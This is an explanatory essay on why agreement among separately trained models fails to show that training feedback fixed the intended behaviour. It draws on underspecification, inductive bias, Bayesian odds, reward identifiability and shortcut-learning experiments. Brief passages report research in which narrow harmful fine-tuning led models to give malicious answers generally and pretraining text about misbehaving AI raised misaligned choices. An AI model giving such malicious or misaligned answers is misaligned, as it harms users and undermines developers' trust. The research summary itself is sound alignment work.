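# Why agreement among trained models does not show that feedback fixed the intended behaviour

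## What is agreement among trained models taken to show?

Current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn high scores. Because nobody writes the finished behaviour in advance as a list of instructions, developers have to test how a model behaves in situations that its training did not cover. One test is to train several copies separately and compare them. If the copies all behave alike in a new situation, it is natural to conclude that the examples or scores settled the behaviour, and therefore that it is the behaviour the developers intended. Both conclusions can be false, for different reasons.

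### Runs, seeds and feedback

A run is one complete training of a model, or one completion of the training stage under study. In each run, a random number generator sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the seed is the number that determines what it generates. Changing only the seed is the easiest way to get a second model to compare with the first. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small networks this way, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data.

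Large language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights for a particular job. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one 2026 model, were pretrained on internet text, other datasets and text from other models, then trained further towards the values in a written "constitution". Paid workers help improve the company's models, partly by choosing which answers they prefer.

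Feedback here means the demonstrations, labels, preferences or rewards whose effect on behaviour is in question. A demonstration is a worked example to imitate, a label is the right answer for a given input, a preference is a judgement that one output is better than another, and a reward is a numerical score. Developers often turn preferences into rewards by training a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to score outputs. The learner is everything else in training: the network's architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the input encoding, the pretraining and the starting weights.

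Developers usually test a model on examples held back from the training collection, which are new to the model but of a familiar kind. Success on them may be weak evidence of how the model handles cases that the training collection would never have produced. Yang and Park's experiment shows how large the difference can be. Their networks first learned geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Fine-tuning then taught them to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities, using questions that took all four cities from the Americas or all four from the rest of the world. On held-back questions of the same kind, the median network was right 89 per cent of the time. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent across the networks, although all of them had finished pretraining with nearly equal scores. Networks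 that failed on the mixed questions did as well on the familiar ones as networks that had more success with the mixed questions.

Test cases differ in how novel they are. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of training on forks with three and five tines and testing on forks with four. The test case lies among the training cases but has no close neighbour in one respect that matters. The same essay also gives a much more novel case, which is training a chatbot and hoping that the result carries over to running the world.

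### An assistant that is brief or correct

In an invented example, a developer wants an assistant that gives correct answers. Each training case is a question with two candidate answers, and the assistant earns a reward for choosing the correct one. For the number of days in April, the candidates are "30" and "31, like most months of the year". For the capital of Australia, they are "Canberra" and "Sydney, the largest city in the country". In every case the developer has collected, the correct answer happens to be the shorter one.

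The rules "be correct" and "be brief" both earn full reward on these cases. Different rules of behaviour that fit the same feedback equally well are called compatible rules, and feedback is underspecified when its compatible rules differ in situations that matter. To find out which rule a trained model follows, the developer needs a probe, a test case on which compatible rules give different answers. The number of days in February is a probe if the candidate answers are "28", which is briefer, and "28, or 29 in a leap year", which is more accurate. More questions like the ones about April and Australia would not help, since both rules earn full reward on all of them.

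D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the idea a formal statement. Let P be the distribution from which the training data come, and let f be a predictor, a function from inputs to answers. The risk of f is

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average penalty ℓ for error when the input X and its correct answer Y come from P. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar risk. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of these near-optimal predictors. In the example, P yields only questions whose correct answer is the shorter one, so "be brief" and "be correct" both have zero risk and both belong to F*. A test on held-back data estimates R_P and nothing else, and so cannot separate them.

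Their definition concerns what a pipeline *could return*, and a pipeline includes the learner. Suppose the learner ends up with "be brief" on every run. The pipeline then returns only one of the two rules, and retraining with new seeds produces no variation. The feedback is still as underspecified as before, because it fits both rules and something other than the feedback determined the choice between them.

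The agreement came from the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to pick some rules compatible with the feedback over others. Length can be measured from the text of an answer alone, but recognising correctness takes knowledge. A network that starts from random weights might therefore learn "be brief" nearly every time, while one whose pretraining included an encyclopaedia might learn "be correct".

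Real language models also show such biases. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can lead a model to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient. Separately fine-tuned models also converged on the same internal representation of general misalignment. The fine-tuning data did not require this similarity, and no one could have told from the similarity alone that a narrower solution existed.

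### The inference and its two gaps

With these terms, the reasoning from agreement to intended behaviour has two steps:

1. Separately trained models agree on a new case, so the feedback determined the behaviour.
2. The feedback determined the behaviour, so it is the intended behaviour.

Suppose the developer trains ten copies of the assistant with ten seeds and asks each about February. All ten choose "28". The reward was the same for both rules, so the first step is wrong to conclude that the reward must have led them to this answer. The ten runs shared a learner as well as the feedback, and a learner with a strong enough bias towards brevity will produce ten matching answers without any help from the feedback. Agreement is feedback-driven when it exists because the feedback rules out the alternatives, and bias-driven when it exists because the learners share an inductive bias. The developer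 cannot tell from the ten answers alone which kind of agreement this is.

Agreement on the right answer does not show that the reward fixed the behaviour either. If all ten models choose "28, or 29 in a leap year", the developer has the intended behaviour, but the reward did not ensure it. Another team that used the same reward data on a different pretrained model could get ten assistants that choose "28", and the first team's results would have given no sign of this.

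The claim that feedback fixed a behaviour is stronger than the claim that models trained from ten seeds agree. It requires the behaviour to stay the same across a stated range of learners and to change when the relevant feedback changes. The developer could bring the assistant closer to meeting these conditions by adding training questions whose correct answer is the longer one. Each would be a disambiguating example, a training example that fits one compatible rule and contradicts another.

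The second step can fail even when the first is sound, because feedback can determine a behaviour without matching the intention behind it. If the developer does add questions about February, but hurried raters mark "28" as the better answer, "Be correct" loses reward and any learner that fits the feedback will choose "28". The feedback produces the agreement, but the behaviour is wrong because the feedback is wrong. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces. In the February case, the pipeline firmly enforces a requirement that nobody had in mind.

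### Whether pretraining counts as learner or as data

Pretraining can count as part of the learner, along with the architecture and the optimiser, or as part of the data, depending on the question. If a developer asks what effect the preference labels had, pretraining is part of the learner, because it ended before the first label arrived and it affects which of the rules compatible with the labels the model will learn. If the developer asks what effect all the training data had, the pretraining text is part of the data. The essay *This motivates research into LLM inductive biases* treats pretraining as part of the learner when it lists filtering the pretraining data among the ways to change a model's inductive biases.

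Suppose ten fine-tuning runs start from one pretrained model and agree on a probe because of something in the pretraining text. The training data then determined the behaviour, but the feedback did not. A developer who does not distinguish the feedback from the rest of the training data will wrongly attribute the behaviour to the preference labels, and may expect it to survive a change of pretrained model.

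Measurements of how much pretraining influences a model's behaviour have so far pointed in different directions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how much text about AI systems behaving badly or well went into pretraining. The resulting base models, which had no fine-tuning, then answered questions in which one of the possible actions was misaligned. On questions related to the added documents, extra text about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent, and extra text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 per cent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on misaligned documents from the same line of work reduced alignment in settings close to those documents. But the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning, and it did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat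 and agent behaviour. OpenAI calls these early negative results. They suggest that later training can remove a tendency acquired in pretraining, at least for some behaviours, so a developer cannot assume either that pretraining explains a given agreement or that the labels do.

### Why replication makes the inference attractive

In most of science, successfully repeating a result gives good reason to believe it. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that only repetition can convince researchers that a result is not an isolated coincidence. Ten training runs whose models agree look like ten repetitions of an experiment.

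Training with new seeds does guard against coincidence. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a fine-tuned system for a research competition. With one seed, the system's error measure fell from .049 to .035 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 items, which made more data look helpful. But the average over three fresh seeds stayed flat at about .040, so the apparent benefit was an accident of the first seed, and a team that had trained with only that seed would have taken it for a real effect.

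Agreement between copies has also tracked accuracy in earlier work. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites work from 2022 in which the rate of disagreement between independently trained copies on unlabelled familiar cases accurately estimated their error rate. It also cites cases in which agreement on new kinds of data rose with agreement on familiar data. Someone who has seen copies agree mostly when they are right has some reason to trust their agreement elsewhere. But these findings relate averages over whole test sets, and an average can hide what happens on a probe, which is a case chosen because rules that did equally well in training give different answers on it. Preference data allow such hidden differences. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that reward models that perform alike on familiar cases can give very different rewards once developers use them in training.

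In the HALDETECT runs, a new seed changed only the starting values of the small set of weights that fine-tuning adds, the order of the data, and which random parts of the network dropout switched off during training. The training items, labels, architecture and pretrained model stayed the same. The National Academies reserve the word "replicability" for consistent results across studies "each of which has obtained its own data". A run with a new seed obtains no new data, so it is closer to analysing the same data again with a different random start.

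Models fine-tuned with different random seeds may vary less than models trained from scratch with different seeds. Yang and Park fine-tuned each of seven pretrained networks with fourteen seeds that changed only the order of the fine-tuning data. For networks that had generalised well or badly at first, the new seeds made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed did. Only networks near the boundary between the two changed much. A team that repeats only the fine-tuning stage could therefore see close agreement among fourteen models and miss most of the variation that training from scratch would have shown.

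Medical researchers face the same problem when they repeat studies of patients. *Observational Research, Randomised Trials, and Two Views of Medical Science* points out that people who doubt such a study usually suspect bias rather than chance, and repeating the study in the same way may repeat the bias. *Perspectives on scientific error* warns that too much direct replication can lead to "precise but wrong answers". As a remedy, it proposes triangulation, which is approaching one question with several methods that have different weaknesses. For trained models, that would mean varying the learner as well as the seed.

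Triangulation has its own limit, which corresponds to the second gap. *Triangulation in biomedical research* notes that different methods can agree because they share flawed data, for instance when one source records patients' outcomes wrongly and biases every analysis in the same direction. If the raters have marked "28" as the right answer for February, changing the model's architecture will not correct the error.

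## How can models agree when the feedback leaves the choice open?

Ten copies of the assistant can all choose "28" for February even though the reward never favoured brevity over correctness. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, explains how. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, it is

p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / p(E),

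where H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. The prior, p(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives. The likelihood, p(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, p(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in.

### Equal fit leaves the odds unchanged

For a model in training, the hypotheses are the rules that it might learn, the evidence is the feedback, and the prior expresses the learner's inductive bias. Since p(feedback) is the same whichever rule is under consideration,

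p(rule | feedback) ∝ p(feedback | rule) × p(rule),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the formula for one rule by the formula for another gives their odds:

p(brief | feedback) / p(correct | feedback) = [p(feedback | brief) / p(feedback | correct)] × [p(brief) / p(correct)].

Both rules fit the original questions equally well, so the first bracketed term equals 1 and training leaves the odds unchanged.

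As a crude form of training, suppose the developer generates 1,000 networks at random and keeps those that earn full reward. Of the 1,000, ninety follow "be brief", ten follow "be correct", and the other 900 get some training question wrong. Discarding the 900 leaves the ratio of "be brief" to "be correct" networks at nine to one, as it was before. If the developer repeated the procedure ten times and picked one surviving network at random each time, the chance that all ten would follow "be brief" is about 35 per cent (0.9^10). With starting odds of 99 to 1, the chance is about 90 per cent.

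Training changes the weights in small steps instead of drawing networks at random, so the odds of learning a given rule can differ from those in a random draw. For example, one rule may be quicker to learn than another. This bias still comes from the learner, so runs that use the same learner tend to share it.

An example that distinguishes the two rules changes the odds at once. Suppose raters prefer the accurate, longer answer about February 90 per cent of the time and err the other 10 per cent. Each judgement for the longer answer is then nine times as probable under "be correct" as under "be brief". If the odds start at nine to one in favour of "be brief", one such judgement makes them even, and a second makes them nine to one in favour of "be correct". A stronger bias takes more judgements to overcome, but if the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of "be brief", three are enough to make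 "be correct" the likelier rule.

Image recognition offers real cases of rules that ordinary training misses. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of birds that mostly appear against natural backgrounds, so either the bird's shape or the background is enough to predict the label. They note that different starting weights do not always produce significantly different models. To find the alternatives, they trained several models together and penalised them for reacting to the same small changes in an image. A second penalty kept the models to variations found in natural images. The models learned features that predicted the labels well but had been missed by standard training.

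### What ten agreeing runs rule out

So far the probabilities have described which rule a learner picks. A developer can use the same formula to assess why models agree. Suppose ten independent runs all gave the same answer to a probe, and there are four possible explanations. The developer has no reason to favour any of them, so each starts with a probability of 0.25.

If the feedback fixed a rule, whether intended or unintended, all ten runs agree with probability 1. If the feedback left two rules open and a shared bias leads each run to learn the same one 99 per cent of the time, all ten agree with probability 0.99¹⁰ + 0.01¹⁰, or about 0.904. If each run is equally likely to learn either rule, the probability is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. Multiplying each likelihood by the prior probability of 0.25 and dividing by the sum of these products gives the posteriors.

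| Explanation | Before the runs | Probability that all ten agree | After the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback fixed the intended rule | 0.25 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Feedback fixed an unintended rule | 0.25 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Feedback left the choice open, and a shared bias picks one rule 99% of the time | 0.25 | 0.904 | 0.31 |
| Feedback left the choice open, and each run picks either rule with equal probability | 0.25 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |

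The ten runs all but rule out the even choice, and the other three explanations share its probability almost equally. The developer has good reason to believe that something is pushing the runs towards one answer, but is nearly as uncertain as before about whether it is the feedback. Whatever the starting probabilities, ten agreeing runs multiply the odds of "feedback fixed it" against "a 99 per cent bias did it" by only about 1.1 (1/0.904).

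The calculation is even less useful for judging whether the behaviour is the intended one. If a shared bias is as likely to favour the intended rule as the unintended one, the probability that a given model follows the intended rule is 0.5 before the runs, and the probability that all ten models follow it is still 0.5 after they agree. With a question as easy as the February one, the developer can read the answer and see whether it is the intended one. But on the same assumption, the probability that a shared bias produced the answer stays at 0.31 whichever answer it is.

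More agreeing runs lower the posterior probability of a bias, unless the bias is so strong that the learner always picks the same rule. A bias that picks one rule 80 per cent of the time would produce ten matching answers about one time in nine, and its posterior in the same calculation would fall to 0.05. For a 99 per cent bias, a hundred agreeing runs lower the posterior to 0.15, and three hundred lower it to 0.02. For a 99.9 per cent bias, three hundred runs lower it only to 0.27.

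### How much dissent can go unseen

Ten agreeing runs are also weak evidence about the eleventh. Medical statisticians met this problem in small trials where no patient had suffered a particular side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive an exact limit for the true rate. For training runs, let π be the probability that a run dissents, meaning that it answers the probe differently from the rest. Then n independent runs all avoid dissent with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of π that makes this probability 0.05:

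π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If ten trained models all pass the test, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance that an eleventh behaves differently is 0.26, so a developer who releases the eleventh cannot rule out a one-in-four chance that it does.

A simpler version is the "rule of three", which puts the limit at about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the formula to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, and give it for samples of more than 30. For ten runs it gives 0.30, which is slightly too high. For a hundred runs without dissent, the limit on the rate of dissent is about 3 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about three hundred runs.

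Carter and Woolson caution against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small group showed no harm. Three hundred runs of a large language model would cost far more than most developers could spend on one test. Claims about how such models behave across seeds therefore usually rest on samples that could easily miss a minority of models that behave differently.

The limit assumes independent runs and applies only to further runs of the same learner, on the same feedback and the same probe. It also does not show why the runs agree, since even a dissent rate of exactly zero could come from a shared bias.

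### Rewards that fit the same data

The brief and correct assistant is an invented case, but research on reward learning, which tries to infer a reward function from human behaviour or preferences, shows that some choices stay open however much data the developer collects.

Many reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model of preference. It assumes that, for a prompt x, a rater prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ with probability

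σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)),

where r is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula. If the better answer scores 3 and the worse one 1, the rater prefers the better one with probability σ(2), about 0.88. If the scores are 103 and 101, the probability is the same. As *Helping or Herding?* points out, the developer can add any constant C(x) to the rewards for a prompt without changing the fit to the preference data at all.

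The constant does no harm when a model chooses among answers to one prompt, but it matters when a developer combines several reward models, because their median score is meaningless if each has its own constant. *Helping or Herding?* therefore adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls scores of 3 and 1 towards 1 and −1. Ten reward models trained with this penalty could all give the better answer a score of about 1. The preference labels account for the gap of 2 between the answers, but the models agree on the level of the scores because of the penalty.

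Demonstrations leave more open. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes an expert's behaviour and infers the reward that the expert was pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised every reward function for which the observed behaviour is optimal, and found that the set is large. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains their condition for an expert who takes action a₁ in every state. The behaviour is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

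(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry.

R lists the reward in each state, P_a holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The vector (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state if the expert keeps acting as observed. The condition therefore requires a₁ to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any alternative leads to. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, because it makes all actions equally good. If R satisfies the condition, so does any positive multiple of R.

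Ng and Russell added preferences of their own to choose among the reward functions that explained the expert's behaviour. Their algorithm favours rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one, and rewards that are small and zero in most states. These preferences are an inductive bias that the designers chose explicitly. Someone who ran the algorithm ten times on the same demonstrations would normally get the same reward function each time, even though many others explain the expert's behaviour equally well.

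Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, even when the supply of data is infinite. One kind is noisy comparisons between complete courses of behaviour, in which raters make more mistakes when the two are close in value. These comparisons leave the reward open in two ways. First, it can be changed by potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a complete course of behaviour, these additions cancel out except for the starting state's number. If all starting states have the same number, every total shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes, just as the constant C(x) drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. Second, the reward can take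 any value for moves that can never occur in the training environment.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the developer wants to do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues give a test for this. Let f(R) be the data a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be the result the developer needs, such as the best course of action. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). By this test, most of the kinds of data they studied are good enough for finding the best behaviour in the environment where the data came from. Many reward functions can therefore fit the data harmlessly, as long as they all lead to the same actions in the situations that matter.

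A change of environment removes this reassurance. If deployment brings states that training could never reach, Skalse and colleagues conclude that the learnt reward will depend mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm. They also prove that much smaller changes can have a similar effect when the data are demonstrations. Suppose that opening a door is equally likely to lead to a safe room or a dangerous one. One reward function gives 1 for either room, while another gives 0 for the safe room and 2 for the dangerous one. Opening the door is worth 1 on average under both, so an expert would behave identically under either. If the door always leads to the dangerous room in deployment, opening it is worth 1 under the first function and 2 under the second. They prove that wherever the odds of moving between states have changed, a reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly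 can assign any value to an action. This result requires that the reward can vary with the state an action leads to, as it does in this example.

More varied data can reduce this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the fact that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity. For a class of problems in which the expert's choices are partly random, they show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve it.

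### The objection that no data ever fix a rule

The report has so far assumed that feedback can fix the rule, but a philosopher might reply that it never does. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Logic alone cannot justify this, because the course of nature could change tomorrow without contradiction. Past success cannot justify it either, because arguing from past success already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

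Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem in 1955 with an invented word. An object is "grue" if it is green when observed before some time t, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before t is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue. People nevertheless all expect green. The emeralds they have seen could not have forced this agreement. Hume attributed people's tendency to extend past patterns to custom, or habit, so in the terms used for trained models, their agreement is bias-driven.

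Goodman's trick works on any feedback. Suppose the developer adds a thousand accurate judgements about February that rule out "be brief". The rule "be correct until 2030 and brief afterwards" still fits every case, as does a version for each later year. For each of these rules, there could be a learner that prefers it. Defining "fixed by the feedback" to mean that no other rule fits would make the phrase useless, because no feedback has ever met that standard.

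The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, give the objection a mathematical form. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty. Whatever it predicts, there are four possible truths about those two kinds: one makes it right about both, two make it right about one, and one makes it right about neither. Averaged over the four, every algorithm is wrong half the time, even one that predicts the opposite of the pattern so far. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. His *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) restates the result as a formula in which performance depends on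 how well two lists of numbers match, each with an entry for every function the algorithm might have to learn.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the claim of equivalence. Giving the four truths equal weight amounts to assuming that the six tasted bowls carry no information about the other two, and Wolpert gave no good reason to assume a world in which learning is impossible. They accept the weaker conclusion that any algorithm whose only input is data must have some inductive bias, since there are situations in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. But they argue that many standard algorithms also take a model as input, meaning a set of candidate hypotheses that the user supplies. Such an algorithm can come with a proof that it does well relative to whatever model the user chose. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise holds that a justification is available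 relative to a model but not absolutely.

### Fixed relative to a range of learners

The claim that feedback fixed a behaviour also needs a second input, namely the range of learners for which it is supposed to hold. Let F be the feedback and let b be an answer to a probe. Then F fixes b relative to a stated range of learners if two conditions hold:

1. Every learner in the range, when trained on F, gives the answer b on all but a small stated share of its runs.
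2. When the developer changes the part of F that bears on the probe so that it supports a different answer, those learners give the different answer.

The second condition excludes behaviour that the learners would show whatever the feedback was. An assistant that chose the short answer even after a thousand judgements against it would satisfy the first condition and fail the second. The first condition is needed because clear evidence can override a bias that is strong when the feedback is ambiguous. An assistant that learned "be brief" from the original questions might switch to "be correct" as soon as it received feedback on questions about February. That switch would not show that the original feedback had ruled out correctness. Only training a learner with a different bias on the original questions could show whether it had.

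Suppose the range contains the two learners mentioned earlier. The network with random starting weights learns "be brief" from the original questions, and the one with an encyclopaedia in its pretraining learns "be correct", so the original feedback does not fix the answer about February. After the developer adds accurate judgements about February, both choose "28, or 29 in a leap year". If the added judgements favour "28" instead, both choose that, so the feedback now fixes the answer relative to these two learners. The rule that turns brief in 2030 fits both the original and the expanded feedback. If feedback fixed an answer only when no rival rule fitted it, neither set would fix this one, and the definition would miss the improvement.

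Teney and colleagues also measure underspecification relative to a hypothesis class, the set of all models that a given architecture can express. The degree of underspecification is the share of that set made up of models that do well on the training and validation data but differ from one another in their predictions on new kinds of data. The same dataset can therefore be badly underspecified for one architecture and much less so for another.

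Accepting the relative definition means conceding a good deal to the sceptic, because no feedback fixes a behaviour for all conceivable learners. The range could always include one that prefers a rule like Goodman's. Leaving that learner out requires judging which learners anyone is likely to build, and experience has to support that judgement. The support will rest on further assumptions, which can also be questioned. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss the philosopher Samir Okasha's suggestion that such a regress is less troubling than Hume's circle. They do not think it settles the matter, but they think arguing over specific assumptions like these is closer to how real inquiries proceed than arguing over whether nature is uniform.

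A narrow range of learners also makes the claim easy to satisfy. If every learner in the range is biased towards brevity, the original questions count as fixing "be brief" relative to that range, even though "be correct" fits them equally well. Ten seeds of one learner are the extreme case, because the range has only one member. To test whether the feedback decides between two rules, the range has to include learners that would tend towards different rules if it didn't. The developer also has to state the range before looking at the results, because otherwise they could exclude any learner that learned a different rule.

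## Which preferences do separately trained networks share?

Learners with very different architectures can still share a bias. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which several image features (cues) predicted the label equally well. They then tested which cues three kinds of network had learned to use.

### An experiment with equally good cues

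One of their datasets, DSprites, contains small images of triangles, squares and ellipses on a black background. The researchers added colour and used training images in which colour, shape, scale and orientation always varied together. In a simplified version with three labels, every image with label 1 might show a small red square, label 2 a medium green triangle, and label 3 a large blue ellipse. A network can get every label right by using any one of the cues. The researchers call this a diagonal training set because the images fill only the diagonal cells of a table with a row for each colour and a column for each shape.

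The off-diagonal images are probes. A small blue triangle has the scale that goes with label 1, the shape that goes with label 2 and the colour that goes with label 3, so the network's answer reveals which cue it used. For K cues with L possible values each, Scimeca and colleagues score a network f on cue k by

acc_k(f) = (1/L^K) Σ Pr[f(X_{i₁,…,i_K}) = i_k],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. The score is the share of images, spread evenly over the combinations, on which the network gives the label that cue k indicates.

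No network can score 100 per cent on two cues, because it gives one answer to each image and the cues on an off-diagonal image indicate different labels. Two cues with three labels make nine combinations. A network that always follows colour also matches shape in only the three combinations where the cues agree, so it scores one third on shape. In general, with L labels, a network that scores perfectly on one cue scores 1/L on every other.

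The researchers trained a feed-forward network, in which each unit connects to every unit in the next layer; ResNet20, which scans the image with small filters; and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. They repeated the training ten times with different starting weights. All three architectures used colour far more than any other cue. In the feed-forward network and the vision transformer, colour was so dominant that the scores for the other cues stayed at 33.3 per cent. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

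Scimeca and colleagues ran the same test on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. No cue dominated as colour had, but all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These cues together could not explain the networks' perfect scores on diagonal images, so the researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue, which this kind of test cannot identify because it only covers cues that researchers have thought to vary.

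On DSprites, thirty runs across three architectures all favoured colour, although three other cues fitted the labels just as well. This agreement is better evidence than ten seeds of one network could provide, but a developer would still be wrong to conclude from it that the labels had ruled out shape. When the researchers varied colour at random in the training images, so that it no longer predicted the label, scale became the dominant cue in all three architectures. The networks share a ranking of cues and rely mainly on the highest-ranked cue that predicts the label.

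### Rival solutions that ordinary training misses

Scimeca and colleagues tested whether networks ignore orientation because they cannot represent a rule based on it. They trained ResNet20 on images with every combination of cues, labelled by one cue at a time, and obtained networks that followed shape, scale or orientation. Each of these networks also fits the diagonal set, because the diagonal images are among those it learned to label. ResNet20 can therefore represent these solutions, but ordinary training on the diagonal set rarely reaches them.

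The researchers then changed the weights of these networks by random amounts and trained them again on the diagonal set. After small changes, the networks still relied on their original cue. After larger ones, they shifted towards colour. Networks that had originally relied on colour returned to it even after large changes. The region of starting weights that leads back to a cue was largest for colour and smallest for orientation.

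In another test, they traced a path through the space of possible weights from a colour solution to an orientation solution, keeping the error on the diagonal set close to zero throughout. The networks along the path followed colour until the path was close to the orientation solution. Some training methods deliberately search for disfavoured solutions like the orientation one, and these methods belong with the experiments that change the learner.

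### Simple functions occupy more of the weight space

One explanation for the shared ranking starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied the map from each setting of the weights to the function that the network then computes. If someone picks the weights at random, the probability P(f) of getting the function f obeys an approximate upper limit:

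P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here a and b are constants (a > 0), and K(f) estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit, so ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand. Only simple functions can therefore be common among random networks.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the idea on functions that take seven binary digits and return one. After training on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, a network could answer the other 64 in 2⁶⁴ ways, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. The resulting functions all fit the training data equally well, so only the prior P(f) distinguishes them. A learner that chose among them with equal probability would do no better than chance on the untrained inputs.

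Earlier researchers had trouble showing that simplicity bias caused good performance because they could not vary the bias much. Mingard and colleagues weakened it in networks whose units apply the tanh function by increasing the spread of the random starting weights. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors when the true function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

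Mingard and colleagues trained networks from 1,000 sets of starting weights on each of several target functions, and the networks learned many different functions despite their shared preference for simplicity. With the strong bias, the most common function was usually simpler than the target, while networks with the weak bias usually learned functions that were too complex. How closely runs agree therefore depends on the alternatives as well as on the bias. Most runs may learn the same compatible rule if it is far simpler than the rest, but runs with the same bias can scatter among many rules that are about equally simple.

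*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect small solutions to be common. If a small network with d layers of w units each can explain the data, a larger network with D layers of W units each can reproduce its behaviour in a huge number of ways, for instance by using some of its units to copy the small network and giving the rest little influence on the output. Madhow and Wang consider a learner that picks a large network at random from all those that fit n training examples. They prove that, with high probability, the chosen network's error rate on new examples is at most on the order of wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is lower when a smaller network can explain the data.

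The theorem covers new examples drawn from the same source as the training data. In the DSprites experiment, a network that follows colour and one that follows shape both fit every diagonal image, so the theorem does not determine which one a random large network will resemble on a probe. The counting argument behind the theorem suggests that the large network will follow whichever rule a smaller network can carry out.

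Scimeca and colleagues estimated the complexity of each cue by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn to label images by it with less than 1 per cent error on the training set. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. ResNet20 favoured the cues in the same order. The number of weights is only a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general.

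### Features that are easier to extract

Simplicity in this sense does not explain every shared preference. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found that when an image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of either one predicted the label, ResNet18, another image network, relied more on the larger object. The rules for using the circle's colour and the square's colour are about equally long, whichever object is larger.

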